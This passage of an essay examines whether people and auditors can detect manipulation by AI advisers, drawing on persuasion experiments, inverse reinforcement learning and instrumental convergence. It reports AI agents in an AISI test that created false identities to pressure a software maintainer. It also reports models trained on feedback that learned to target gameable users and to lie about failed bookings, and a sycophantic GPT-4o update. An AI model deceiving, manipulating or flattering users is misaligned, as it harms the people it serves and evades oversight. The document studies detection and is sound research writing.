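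However, Nora lacks the advantages of someone watching a chess game. Yudkowsky can predict the result of the game only because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. Everyone also agrees on what counts as winning, the result is known within hours, and evenly matched players should win about equally often, so the spectator knows what to compare the result with.

### Compared with what?

To say that the adviser influenced Nora, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare an AI system with a policy of doing nothing. People's preferences change even without AI, and could develop along many different paths, some more likely than others. On this account, a system influences someone's preferences if it changes the probabilities of those paths:

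P(path | system) ≠ P(path | no action).

This gives the counterfactual baseline a precise meaning, but Nora still can't observe that baseline in her own case. By this measure, every good teacher is also an influence. Suppose that without advice 40 per cent of nurses would choose the clinics, compared with 60 per cent after honest advice and 65 per cent after talking to Nora's adviser. The adviser raises the share by 25 percentage points compared with no advice, but honest advice would raise it by 20.

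To detect the other 5 points, the union would need an honest adviser for comparison and about 1,500 nurses in each group. About 60 nurses in each group would be enough to detect the 25-point difference.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers can create a baseline by randomly assigning people to different AIs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this under fairly realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

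The researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against 1,422 people's existing views of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without this instruction. After eight weeks, 632 of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

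The covert arguments shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the 95 per cent confidence interval just touched zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

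One reason for the small effect is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in its group never encountered the subject. The numbers were this low even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through to raise them. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though, because Velez and colleagues estimated that people who did receive the arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than 0.36. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

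These results are reassuring about covert political influence through a chatbot that people use for other things, but less so for Nora. She consults her adviser about the decision it is trying to influence, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Earlier in the study, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, after instructing it either to present social media more positively or to be balanced. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

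The researchers also kept the covert chatbot restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. A more capable system with its own goals might find better opportunities to influence people or use each one more effectively. The experiment can't show how much larger its effect would be.

### How many people does it take to see the effect?

Suppose an auditor compares the average opinion of n people who used a suspect chatbot with that of n people who used an ordinary one. If opinions are measured in standard deviations, chance typically makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n). To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the auditor should ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 times this amount. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d, d has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 times √(2/n). It must therefore be 2.8 times √(2/n),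 which gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d².

The table applies this formula to the effects that Velez and colleagues found. The last column shows how often a perfect judge could tell, from one person's final opinion alone, whether that person had been in the influenced group, if both groups were equally likely beforehand. It uses the total variation formula for a single message and assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.

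| Influence | Shift in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Best accuracy for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | about 13,600 | 50.7% |
| Conversation with a chatbot that favoured social media | 0.168 | about 560 | 53.3% |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | about 121 | 57.1% |

In the final survey by Velez and colleagues, 2,566 respondents were enough because the researchers already knew each person's earlier views. Adjusting for those views made the study roughly as precise as an unadjusted study four or five times its size.

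The covert effect was too small for the people it affected to notice, since nobody can tell that their opinion has moved by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Even the effect of the open conversation, which was large by the standards of political persuasion, would be hard to detect from one person's final opinion. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the covert one could still matter in a close election.

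Participants' impressions of the chatbot were a clearer sign of its covert arguments than changes in their opinions. Participants who used the covert chatbot agreed more strongly than the control group that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.128 standard deviations. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 960 people in each group to detect this difference, compared with 13,600 for the change in opinions. Asking many users whether a chatbot seems to be persuading them may therefore be a better way to detect covert persuasion than measuring changes in their views. However, the participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert. A system better at concealing its influence might not create this impression.

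### Delay and irreversible harm

Outcomes can take a long time to appear. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys, none of which detected an effect. Nora might need a year at the clinics to find out whether the job suits her. If the adviser talks to 200 nurses a month and the union waits a year to see how the first group has fared, the adviser will have talked to about 2,400 nurses by then.

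Early results can also be misleading. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points of reward. But they turn him into a believer, and after that the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Its total reward is positive only from the third step. An auditor who checked after the first step would find that Bob was annoyed and the system had gained nothing, and would see no apparent motive for manipulating him. Nora's adviser could similarly give her honest advice for months, even if this set back its objective, so that she would trust it when the clinics made their offer.

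Some harm can't be undone. Nora may be able to get her old job back, but someone who has lost their savings may never recover them, and an official persuaded to give an AI control of an important system may be unable to take it back. Outcome tests are most useful for modest-stakes decisions that many people make, because later users can learn from the early cases. They offer little protection against a system that behaves honestly until one decision is important enough for it to manipulate someone.

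### Other causes

Even a large difference in outcomes may have an innocent explanation. Nurses who consult a career adviser are probably more likely to be thinking of leaving already, so more of them would move even if the adviser were honest. Random assignment solves this problem, but usually only the company that runs the adviser can do it, and a company paid by the clinics would have little reason to.

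It is hard to identify causes in data from real conversations without random assignment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for potentially "disempowering" conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. These were conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

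The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The timing partly matched the release of two new models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### Which outcome should one measure?

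Velez and colleagues knew which opinion to measure because they had chosen it themselves. An outside auditor might have to check many opinions, but this is as manageable as checking many phrases. Checking 1,000 opinions would raise the number of people needed to detect the covert effect from about 13,600 to about 41,500 in each group.

A bigger problem is that the auditor could measure the right opinion and still miss the effect. The covert chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. The researchers roughly estimated that opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations toward basic income and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. Because there were nearly twice as many supporters, these shifts would have mostly cancelled out, changing average support by only about 0.006 standard deviations. To detect this by comparing average support between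 people who used the covert chatbot and people who didn't, an auditor would need several hundred thousand people in each group. The researchers could find the effect with far fewer because they knew to look for movement away from each person's original view.

A system with different goals for different people could be equally hard to detect from averages. A system's objective could also be something nobody had thought to measure. For example, the union might count how many nurses moved to the clinics when the adviser's objective was to make nurses depend on it for every decision.

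### Deliberation as a baseline

Good advice also changes people's minds, so an auditor needs a standard for which changes are legitimate. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as that standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The organisers measure the participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about whether taxes should rise might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

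Deliberative polls are a cheap approximation to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, because researchers can reuse the results of polls that have already taken place.

Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American polls on chatbots, democratic reform, climate, and taxes and benefits. They recruited 4,088 people in the US and had about three-quarters of them discuss some of the proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The others talked to a model about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

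People's views changed by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. Average opinion tended to shift as it had in the deliberative polls, and the association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals. It did not appear among people who talked about travel, so just using a chatbot or reconsidering the questions did not explain it.

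One difference between the two processes was that the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while talking to an AI did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone with opposing views would be less likely to do.

The comparison is best suited to finding broad bias. A model could behave honestly on 64 proposals and manipulate people only on the one relevant to its goals, and its overall results would still look good. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining each large difference individually, and say differences that benefit the model's developer would be especially concerning. But manipulation would raise no suspicion if it moved people in the same direction as the deliberative poll did.

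The baseline also becomes less reliable as AI becomes more capable. Citizens in a deliberative poll can use only the evidence and experts available at the time. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A system that knew much more than the experts might have good reasons for moving people in the opposite direction from the poll.

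Nora could try a small version of a deliberative poll on her two job offers by asking several well-informed colleagues with different opinions to discuss the choice with her.

### Asking the person afterwards

Another possible test is whether Nora is still glad a year later that she moved to the clinics. In the bookshop experiment, most people kept their books even after the researchers revealed which ones were sponsored. Such approval is some evidence against manipulation, particularly when people know how they were influenced, but it is a poor test if the influence changed the preferences they use to judge the result.

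Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating unhealthy food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

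The same is true of Bob. Before he sees any conspiracy theories, he wants the system never to show him any, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants the system always to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, so whether the system has served him well depends on whether he is asked before or after he becomes a believer. If the auditor asks him afterwards, the system can pass the test through the influence that the test is supposed to detect.

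The auditor could instead use the person's original preferences, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI encourages him to become one and he turns out to hate it, an AI judged by his original preferences should still keep him writing poetry. The auditor could also use the preferences he would have developed without the AI. But this again requires the unobservable baseline, and it would not allow an AI to help people develop better preferences than they would have had on their own.

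Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find problems with all of them. The most cautious standard allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, the AI can meet this standard only by doing nothing.

They also point out that the same numbers can fit a harmless case. Suppose the system introduces Bob to classical music, which he dislikes at first and then comes to love. His preferences could change in exactly the same way as in the conspiracy example, but few people would object. So even a complete record of what Bob wanted at every moment would not show an auditor whether he had been manipulated. The auditor would also have to know how the change came about.

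Suppose Nora's adviser spends months persuading her that her career matters more than living near her family. She might then take the job at the clinics and be happy with it. Regret would be stronger evidence against the adviser than approval would be in its favour, because she would be unhappy with the move even after the adviser had shifted her preferences toward the clinics. Still, people can also regret a choice that an AI honestly helped them make, as the unhappy poet did.

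### How users rate misleading conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people's approval is a useful signal in practice. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, they seemed to have acted against their values, such as by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me".

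The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards "a core part of the challenge".

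However, the study compared different conversations rather than following the same users over time. Some of these conversations contained signs of what the user had done. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the lower ratings for these conversations are not surprising. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations more favourably than average, and most continued to hold the beliefs. We would expect this from the problem with Alice and Bob. Someone who regrets sending a message can see that it conflicted with her values, but someone who has adopted false beliefs will use them to judge the conversation that led to them. Asking people afterwards may therefore reveal influence on a particular action but miss influence on their beliefs.

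In these conversations, users usually asked for the advice or reassurance Claude gave them, and Claude was not pursuing a hidden objective. If an AI had its own goals and could choose which of people's beliefs to change, it might learn to change the ones they would later use to judge it.

### Traces outside the conversation

Sometimes an AI's actions leave evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had tried to deceive real people during one of its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

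In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, but a human reviewer refused to approve the code. The institute found out because its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff then examined the agent's activity and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the unauthorised behaviour began.

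The monitoring worked even though nobody was looking for deception, because staff knew roughly what normal data transfers looked like. But it detected the route the agent used to reach the internet, not its attempts to deceive people. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. The reviewer could judge the code itself without knowing who was behind the request or what they wanted.

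AISI warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and mistakes in some instructions made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. AISI had also given the agents their goal, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The incident does show that deception can arise as a means to an ordinary goal, and that its side effects can expose it.

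Nora's adviser would leave fewer traces of this kind. It doesn't need to move data or create false accounts, because it only talks to her. Its only effects outside the conversation are her own decisions, and there is no record of what she would normally have decided.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but showing that a system falls under the ban requires evidence about both its behaviour and its effects. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

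The bookshop experiment shows how hard this combination is to establish. The researchers could show that the chatbot used persuasive techniques and, because they had a comparison group, that it changed people's choices. But it would be hard to show significant harm from a free e-book that the reader is happy to keep.

Nora would have even more difficulty. If the adviser did no more than select true facts, she would first have to show that this was manipulative or deceptive. That would not be enough, because the experiments on manipulative cues found only a weak link between such techniques and their effects. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have stayed at the hospital, and that moving had harmed her, even if she now preferred the clinics.

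A regulator could have an easier time than Nora. It could act before harm occurred if the harm was reasonably likely, and Article 5 covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as an individual. Comparing thousands of nurses might provide evidence that Nora could never get from her own case. But the regulator would need access to the company's records, and an honest adviser to compare them with.

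## What changes when the AI's goals are not understood?

When a salesman praises a car, most people discount what he says because they know he wants to sell it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) likewise counts both an understanding of common marketing tactics and assumptions about marketers' goals as persuasion knowledge. Nora could learn the tactics from a list of manipulative cues, but she couldn't learn from it what her AI adviser is trying to achieve.

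Even when a motive is familiar, people can guard against it only if they think of it. According to a summary in *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether consumers infer a motive to persuade depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. Nora is busy comparing pensions and shift patterns, and a career adviser doesn't make her think of sales commissions.

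If she knows the motive, she also knows which advice to discount. Suppose she is undecided, an honest adviser picks the better job 80 per cent of the time, and she thinks there is an even chance that hers has an aim of its own. If that aim could only be to fill posts at the clinics, she should be 60 per cent confident in the clinics when it recommends them. She should still be 80 per cent confident in the hospital when it recommends the hospital, since an adviser working for the clinics would never do that. If the aim could equally be to fill posts at either employer, she should be only 65 per cent confident in whichever job it recommends.

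### Concealed, unguessed and ungraspable goals

Nora might not know her adviser's goal for three different reasons, and they leave her with different things to look for.

The adviser may be concealing a familiar goal, such as earning a referral fee. Nora can suspect this herself, ask who pays for the service and check whether the advice favours the payer. Once she knows about the fee, she can treat the adviser like any other salesman. The experiments described so far mostly test this case, because researchers gave the AI goals that participants would have recognised at once.

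People may also fail to guess a goal that they could easily understand. Suppose the adviser is trying to place nurses who rely on it with employers that haven't yet chosen an AI system to run their rotas. If someone told Nora this, she could check whether its recommendations followed employers' software contracts more closely than nurses' needs. Otherwise, she might look for a referral fee, find none and wrongly conclude that the adviser is neutral.

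Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This orthogonality thesis gives a reason to expect goals that people wouldn't guess. For example, an AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. People tend to assume more familiar motives. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's observation that old science fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that even a giant insect would be attracted to human women. However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't show that training is likely to produce an AI with such a goal.

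Counting sand is a strange goal, but it is easy to understand. A third possibility is that the adviser has a goal Nora couldn't understand even if it described the goal honestly. It might be pursuing a pattern in how staff move between thousands of employers that matches no human concept and would take a million terms to write down. She would then learn almost nothing from a confession, which is one of the usual ways people discover lies. She also couldn't use Vinge's principle to predict the result, because she wouldn't know what counted as success.

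She could still discover that the adviser steers her toward the clinics whatever she says about her circumstances. That is enough for her to discount its advice on this decision, even if she never learns why it prefers the clinics. But she won't know which of her other decisions matter to the adviser's goals, so she can't tell where else to be careful.

### Many goals fit the same advice

The adviser's goal can be hard to work out from its behaviour. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They represent a goal as a reward function, which scores each action an agent could take in each situation, and try to infer that function from what the agent does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything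 makes every possible behaviour optimal, because no action is better than any other.

Suppose Nora's adviser recommends the clinics to nurses who need money and the hospital to nurses who want regular hours, and that this is good advice. At least four explanations fit:

| The adviser's goal | How it acts on the goal |
|---|---|
| To find nurses jobs that suit them | Competently |
| To win nurses' trust so that they come back | Competently |
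| To find nurses jobs that don't suit them | By always choosing what serves the goal worst |
| None | By following a fixed habit |

An observer could tell the adviser that wants to help from the one that wants trust by finding a nurse who would trust it more if it gave her bad advice. In general, if an agent acts optimally, observing it in every possible environment would reveal its goal, apart from harmless differences of scale. But for Nora's adviser, those environments would include one where every nurse trusts it and nobody is checking. An adviser with a long-term plan might also use a test to win more trust.

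The third adviser is a different problem, because no observation could ever tell it apart from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this with a simple argument. Let R be a reward function and p a "planner", which is whatever turns a goal into behaviour, including any mistakes. The behaviour is then p(R). Now define a reversed planner, -p, which treats every goal as its opposite, so that -p(R) = p(-R). If we give the reversed planner the reversed goal, the two reversals cancel:

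-p(-R) = p(R).

An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. An observer therefore cannot tell the two apart by their behavior, even knowing what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler description isn't enough to rule out the second one, even if it seems absurd. Adding two minus signs hardly makes a description longer, and "it has no goal and just does this" may be the shortest description of all. They accept that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree in those judgments. They conclude that people must share assumptions about how others think that can't come from observation alone.

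Suppose the adviser tells a nurse to take a job at the clinics when the hospital would have suited her better. It may be trying to help her but overestimating how much pay matters, or it may be working for the clinics and emphasising pay because that persuades people. If both would lead to the same recommendations, watching more conversations won't show which explanation is right.

The more capable an AI is, the less plausible it is that its errors are accidental. If a system almost never makes mistakes on questions that people can check, a long run of mistakes in favour of one employer looks suspicious. But people have to recognise the mistakes first, which is harder when the AI is much more capable than they are. They can also overestimate its competence, since a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement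 Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from standard assumptions before an observer draws false conclusions about its goal.

### Knowing the goal may not be enough

Even an observer who knows an AI's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Everyone knows what outcome the AI is trying to maximise, and it has correctly learned how both treatments affect its current patients. A succeeds for 40 per cent of them and B for 60 per cent.

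The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Its past behaviour is consistent with two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the treatments. If it holds the first, it would expect A to succeed for 20 per cent of the new patients and B for 80 per cent, so it would choose B. If it holds the second, it would expect A to succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so it would choose A.

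Nora's adviser might likewise have given sound advice about courses and pay rises for years, but that record would only partly determine what it does when the clinics make their offer. An auditor doesn't always need an exact prediction, though. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular actions, which is enough if those are the harmful ones. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests finding the full range of goals that fit a model's behaviour and using it to set an upper bound on the probability of harm. For a system that has never had an opportunity to do serious harm, that range might still be too wide to be reassuring.

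### Do different goals need the same means?

Nora may not need to know the adviser's final goal if she can recognise the steps toward it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI whose goal is to count sand and one whose goal is to calculate pi can both do more if they keep running and nobody changes their goals. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who called such tendencies "basic drives". *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares these agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

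Some means are useful for many different goals, which is the best reason for thinking that people could detect manipulation by an AI whose goals they don't understand. For an AI adviser, these means would include people's trust, access to their accounts and not being switched off or replaced. Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents are easier to predict in this way, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them. The capability gap would then make this part of the adviser's behaviour easier to predict.

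But an honest adviser needs most of the same things as one with a hidden objective. It can't help Nora if she doesn't trust it, and it gives better advice if it can read the job offers in her email. Suppose 90 per cent of advisers with a hidden objective ask for access to her email, and 60 per cent of honest ones do. If Nora initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that her adviser had a hidden objective, the request should raise that only to about 1.5 per cent.

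She would learn more from situations where helping her would reduce the AI's influence over her. An honest adviser should be willing to give up access it no longer needs, suggest that she ask a colleague, and help her move to a better service. Discouraging all of these would be a much stronger warning sign. She learns less if it cooperates, because a capable system might accept losing one user to avoid looking suspicious.

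A narrow goal may not require any of these means. If the adviser's only aim is to get Nora to the clinics, one good conversation could be enough. The adviser wouldn't need her email or her lasting trust, and it could succeed even if somebody switched it off the next day. Looking for attempts to gain influence is therefore more likely to work against systems with large, long-term goals than against those whose goals require only one small thing from each person.

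In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful for its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might have some use for Nora's trust but be unwilling to deceive her to get it.

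Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, under most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prefer to enter it nine times out of twelve. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, so it is weak evidence of what a real system would prefer.

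Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Someone watching for manipulation can rely on a weaker claim, since attempts to gain trust or access are worth looking for even if only some systems make them. But this reasoning may be weakest for goals that people couldn't grasp. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* points out that predictions of power-seeking usually assume that an AI would understand the world roughly as people do. If it doesn't, it might pursue its goal by means that nobody would think to look for.

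### Manipulation that nobody planned

The adviser might also manipulate Nora without anyone planning it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive systems might develop, warns that training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce AI that tells people what they want to hear, even if no one intends to build a persuasive system.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs up from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage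 that behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of not seeing any gameable users. Reading 150 lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but the auditor needs conversations with real users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language use their own prompts, and the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no worse on them than the original model.

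Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes made it less visible. In another setting, a chatbot that ran into an error when booking tickets learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

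Asking the model for its motive wouldn't necessarily have helped. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Often, it also wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit, but it didn't admit this in its messages to the user. If this was its real reasoning, it would be evidence that the model intended to manipulate people. But the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

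The users in this experiment were simulated, and the models are now very old. The descriptions of gameable users usually hinted that they were gullible, though the model still targeted them without such hints. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn to manipulate selectively without anyone wanting it to, but not how often commercial training produces this behaviour.

### Sycophancy

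A milder form of the same problem, sycophancy, has appeared in a public product. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

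OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the positive results. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The testers' unease was better evidence than the users' approval, which is unsurprising when the fault is sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, so their false alarm rate is unknown. The problem was also conspicuous and affected many people at once. A model that flattered only the most susceptible 2 per cent of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

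Researchers disagree about how much human feedback is to blame for the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how it could be a cause. If 20 per cent of a model's answers agree with a user's false claim, but 40 per cent of its highest-rated answers do, training the model to produce more answers like the highest-rated ones will make it agree more often. Sharma and colleagues found that even a system trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two responses.

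Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the user was often right. Context had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Nora's adviser could therefore become more sycophantic simply because it is given a profile of her.

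If Nora suspects manipulation, she will probably ask who benefits, but sycophancy may benefit nobody in particular. The adviser has no favourite employer and encourages her toward whichever job she already prefers. A union might find that the same share of nurses moved to the clinics after sycophantic advice as after honest advice, because those who moved by mistake could offset those who stayed by mistake. The effects of the covert arguments about basic income cancelled out in much the same way.

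Nora could also use her consistency test, in which she starts a new conversation and claims to prefer the other job, to distinguish sycophancy from a hidden preference for the clinics. A sycophantic adviser would tend to change its recommendation to match her stated preference, while one working for the clinics would keep steering her toward them. An honest adviser might also take her preference into account, but it should mention the same serious drawbacks each time.

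### What if present systems have no stable goals?

A sceptic might say that looking for an AI's hidden goals makes no sense because present systems don't have stable goals. In most of the experiments described so far, the goal came from an instruction that researchers could change or delete. Thorstad notes that many arguments about AI risk assume that a system can accurately be described as having goals and optimising for them, an assumption that may not be obviously true.

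Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want this piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They think that measures of goal-directedness show how well a particular model of goals fits the mouse, rather than a fact about the mouse itself. The same uncertainty applies to an adviser that keeps recommending the clinics. But their argument is about measurement, and they accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

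If the sceptics are right, Nora needn't worry that today's advisers are secretly pursuing long-term plans of their own. Her adviser could still promote the clinics because a company told it to, or have learned to say whatever earns a thumbs up. It might also adopt a goal for a single task and deceive people to achieve it, as the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test did. None of this requires a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next. We also still wouldn't know whether future systems, which may work on the same task for weeks, will have more lasting goals.

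The lack of a stable goal could even make manipulation harder to detect. If an AI adviser misleads three nurses, pushing one toward clinic work, another toward hospital work and the third toward leaving the profession, an audit for hidden objectives could correctly find none.

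## Does detection get harder as the AI becomes more capable?

A more capable AI adviser might become more persuasive, better at hiding its manipulation, or both, but only better concealment would make the manipulation harder to detect. Persuasion and concealment are different skills. A barrister can persuade a jury that knows whose side she is on, while a pickpocket's accomplice who asks for directions hides his purpose without changing anyone's mind.

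Suppose one version of Nora's adviser raises the share of nurses who choose the clinics by 10 percentage points, and careful readers flag 40 per cent of its manipulative conversations. If a more capable version has the same effect but readers flag only 20 per cent, with no change in their false alarm rate, detection has become harder. If the new version raises the share by 20 points and readers still flag 40 per cent, it has become more persuasive but no harder to detect. Most experiments with capable models measure only how far beliefs or choices move, so we can't use them to tell these two cases apart.

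### Three ways capability could defeat detection

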